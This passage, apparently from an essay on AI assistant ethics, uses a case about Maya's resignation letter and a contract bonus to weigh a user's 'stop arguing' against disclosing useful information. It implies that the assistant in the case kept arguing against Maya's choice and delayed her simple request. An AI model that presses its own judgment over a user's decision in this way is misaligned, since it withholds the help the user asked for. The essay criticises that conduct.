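The case would be harder if she had written, "Stop arguing with me," before the assistant noticed the bonus clause. Davis's principle counts against saying anything, but staying silent could cost her money. The assistant could give her the letter and ask whether she wants to hear about a date in her contract that affects her pay. Someone who takes "stop" literally will think even this is too much, and someone who cares most about the money will want the assistant to state the amount. Asking at least leaves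 the choice to her. If she says no or ignores the question, the assistant shouldn't ask again.

If the assistant had kept to these limits, Maya would have gone to bed earlier. Its first reply would have been the letter and two sentences saying that her savings would last about ten months at her current spending and that a bonus was due in three weeks if she stayed. She would have answered that she'd rather go now, and the assistant might have asked what date to put at the top. The next day, it would have told her where small bakeries buy their flour.
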